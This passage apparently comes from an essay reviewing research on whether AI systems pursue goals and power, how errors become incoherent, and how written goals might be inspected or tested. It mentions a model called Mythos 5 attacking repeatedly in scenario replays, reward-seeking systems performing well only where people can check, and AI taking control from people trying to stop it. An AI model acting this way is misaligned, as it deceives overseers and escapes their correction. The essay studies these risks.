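In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would delay the milk. Gallow also calculates what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. Such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources.

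In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but questions how much this helps us predict what an agent will do, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Prediction is easier if the agent has a good chance of getting almost absolute power.

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that chooses rationally given its desires, so their conclusions don't apply directly to a system that only reacts. Knowing what such a system's training rewarded is more useful for predicting what it will do.

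Some evidence suggests that today's systems often fail without pursuing any stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates consistent errors from incoherent ones. A delivery robot's errors are consistent if it always takes parcels to the same wrong house and incoherent if it picks a different wrong house each time. When models reasoned or acted for longer, their errors became more incoherent, and smarter models weren't consistently more coherent. This makes accidents more likely relative to carefully planned takeovers, but accidents can also be very harmful. Some failures also recur, as when Mythos 5 attacked again in replays of the same scenario.

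A system with modest aims may also become more dangerous over time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that seek reward or something similar, a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about means. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such systems may try to do well only in ways that people can check. Their motives might also become more ambitious while in use, for instance because copies share information.

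An AI system can therefore do serious harm without an explicit goal hierarchy. But to take control from people who were trying to stop it, a system would have to get past obstacles that never came up in its training. That probably requires reasoning about means and ends, although the system might act from a mixture of motives.

### Inspecting and correcting a goal

People may want AI systems to have explicit goals even if the systems can work without them. A written goal is easy to read, and a user can change it without retraining the system. Tarsney describes *language agents*, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and the system carries it out. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

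Messy systems are harder to correct than clean ones, where replacing the goal would redirect everything else. According to Carlsmith, changing a messy system's goal might require changing its rules of thumb, its tastes and what it pays attention to. For example, you couldn't stop a digger wasp from feeding her larvae by deleting a single instruction.

But inspecting a written goal helps only if that goal drives the system's behaviour. The instructions to the language model that picked up useless keys, for example, didn't mention collecting anything. Watching a system during training may not reveal such a mismatch either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motives can produce almost identical behaviour during training.

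Developers sometimes write a *constitution*, a set of principles that a model is supposed to follow. *From personas to intentions* suggests reconstructing a model's implicit constitution from its behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal activity. This should be easier if the traits of the simulated Assistant explain most of what the model does. But Anthropic isn't sure whether later stages of training also give models goals that don't belong to the Assistant.

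Outcome devaluation suggests a more direct test, in which researchers change an agent's written goal, or tell the agent that its target is now worthless, and see whether its behaviour changes immediately. If the agent carries on as before, like an overtrained rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, the written goal probably wasn't controlling its behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes similar tests, which use interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems that store information about them. A language model might pass such a test and still have other goals that nobody thought to test for.

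Minai thinks we can't fully align a generally intelligent machine, and should expect only the kind of good behaviour we expect from decent people and trained animals. People live safely with dogs without being able to read their goals because a dog can do only limited damage and we have thousands of years of experience of what dogs want. We would have neither advantage with a powerful new AI system, so knowing its goals would be much more important.
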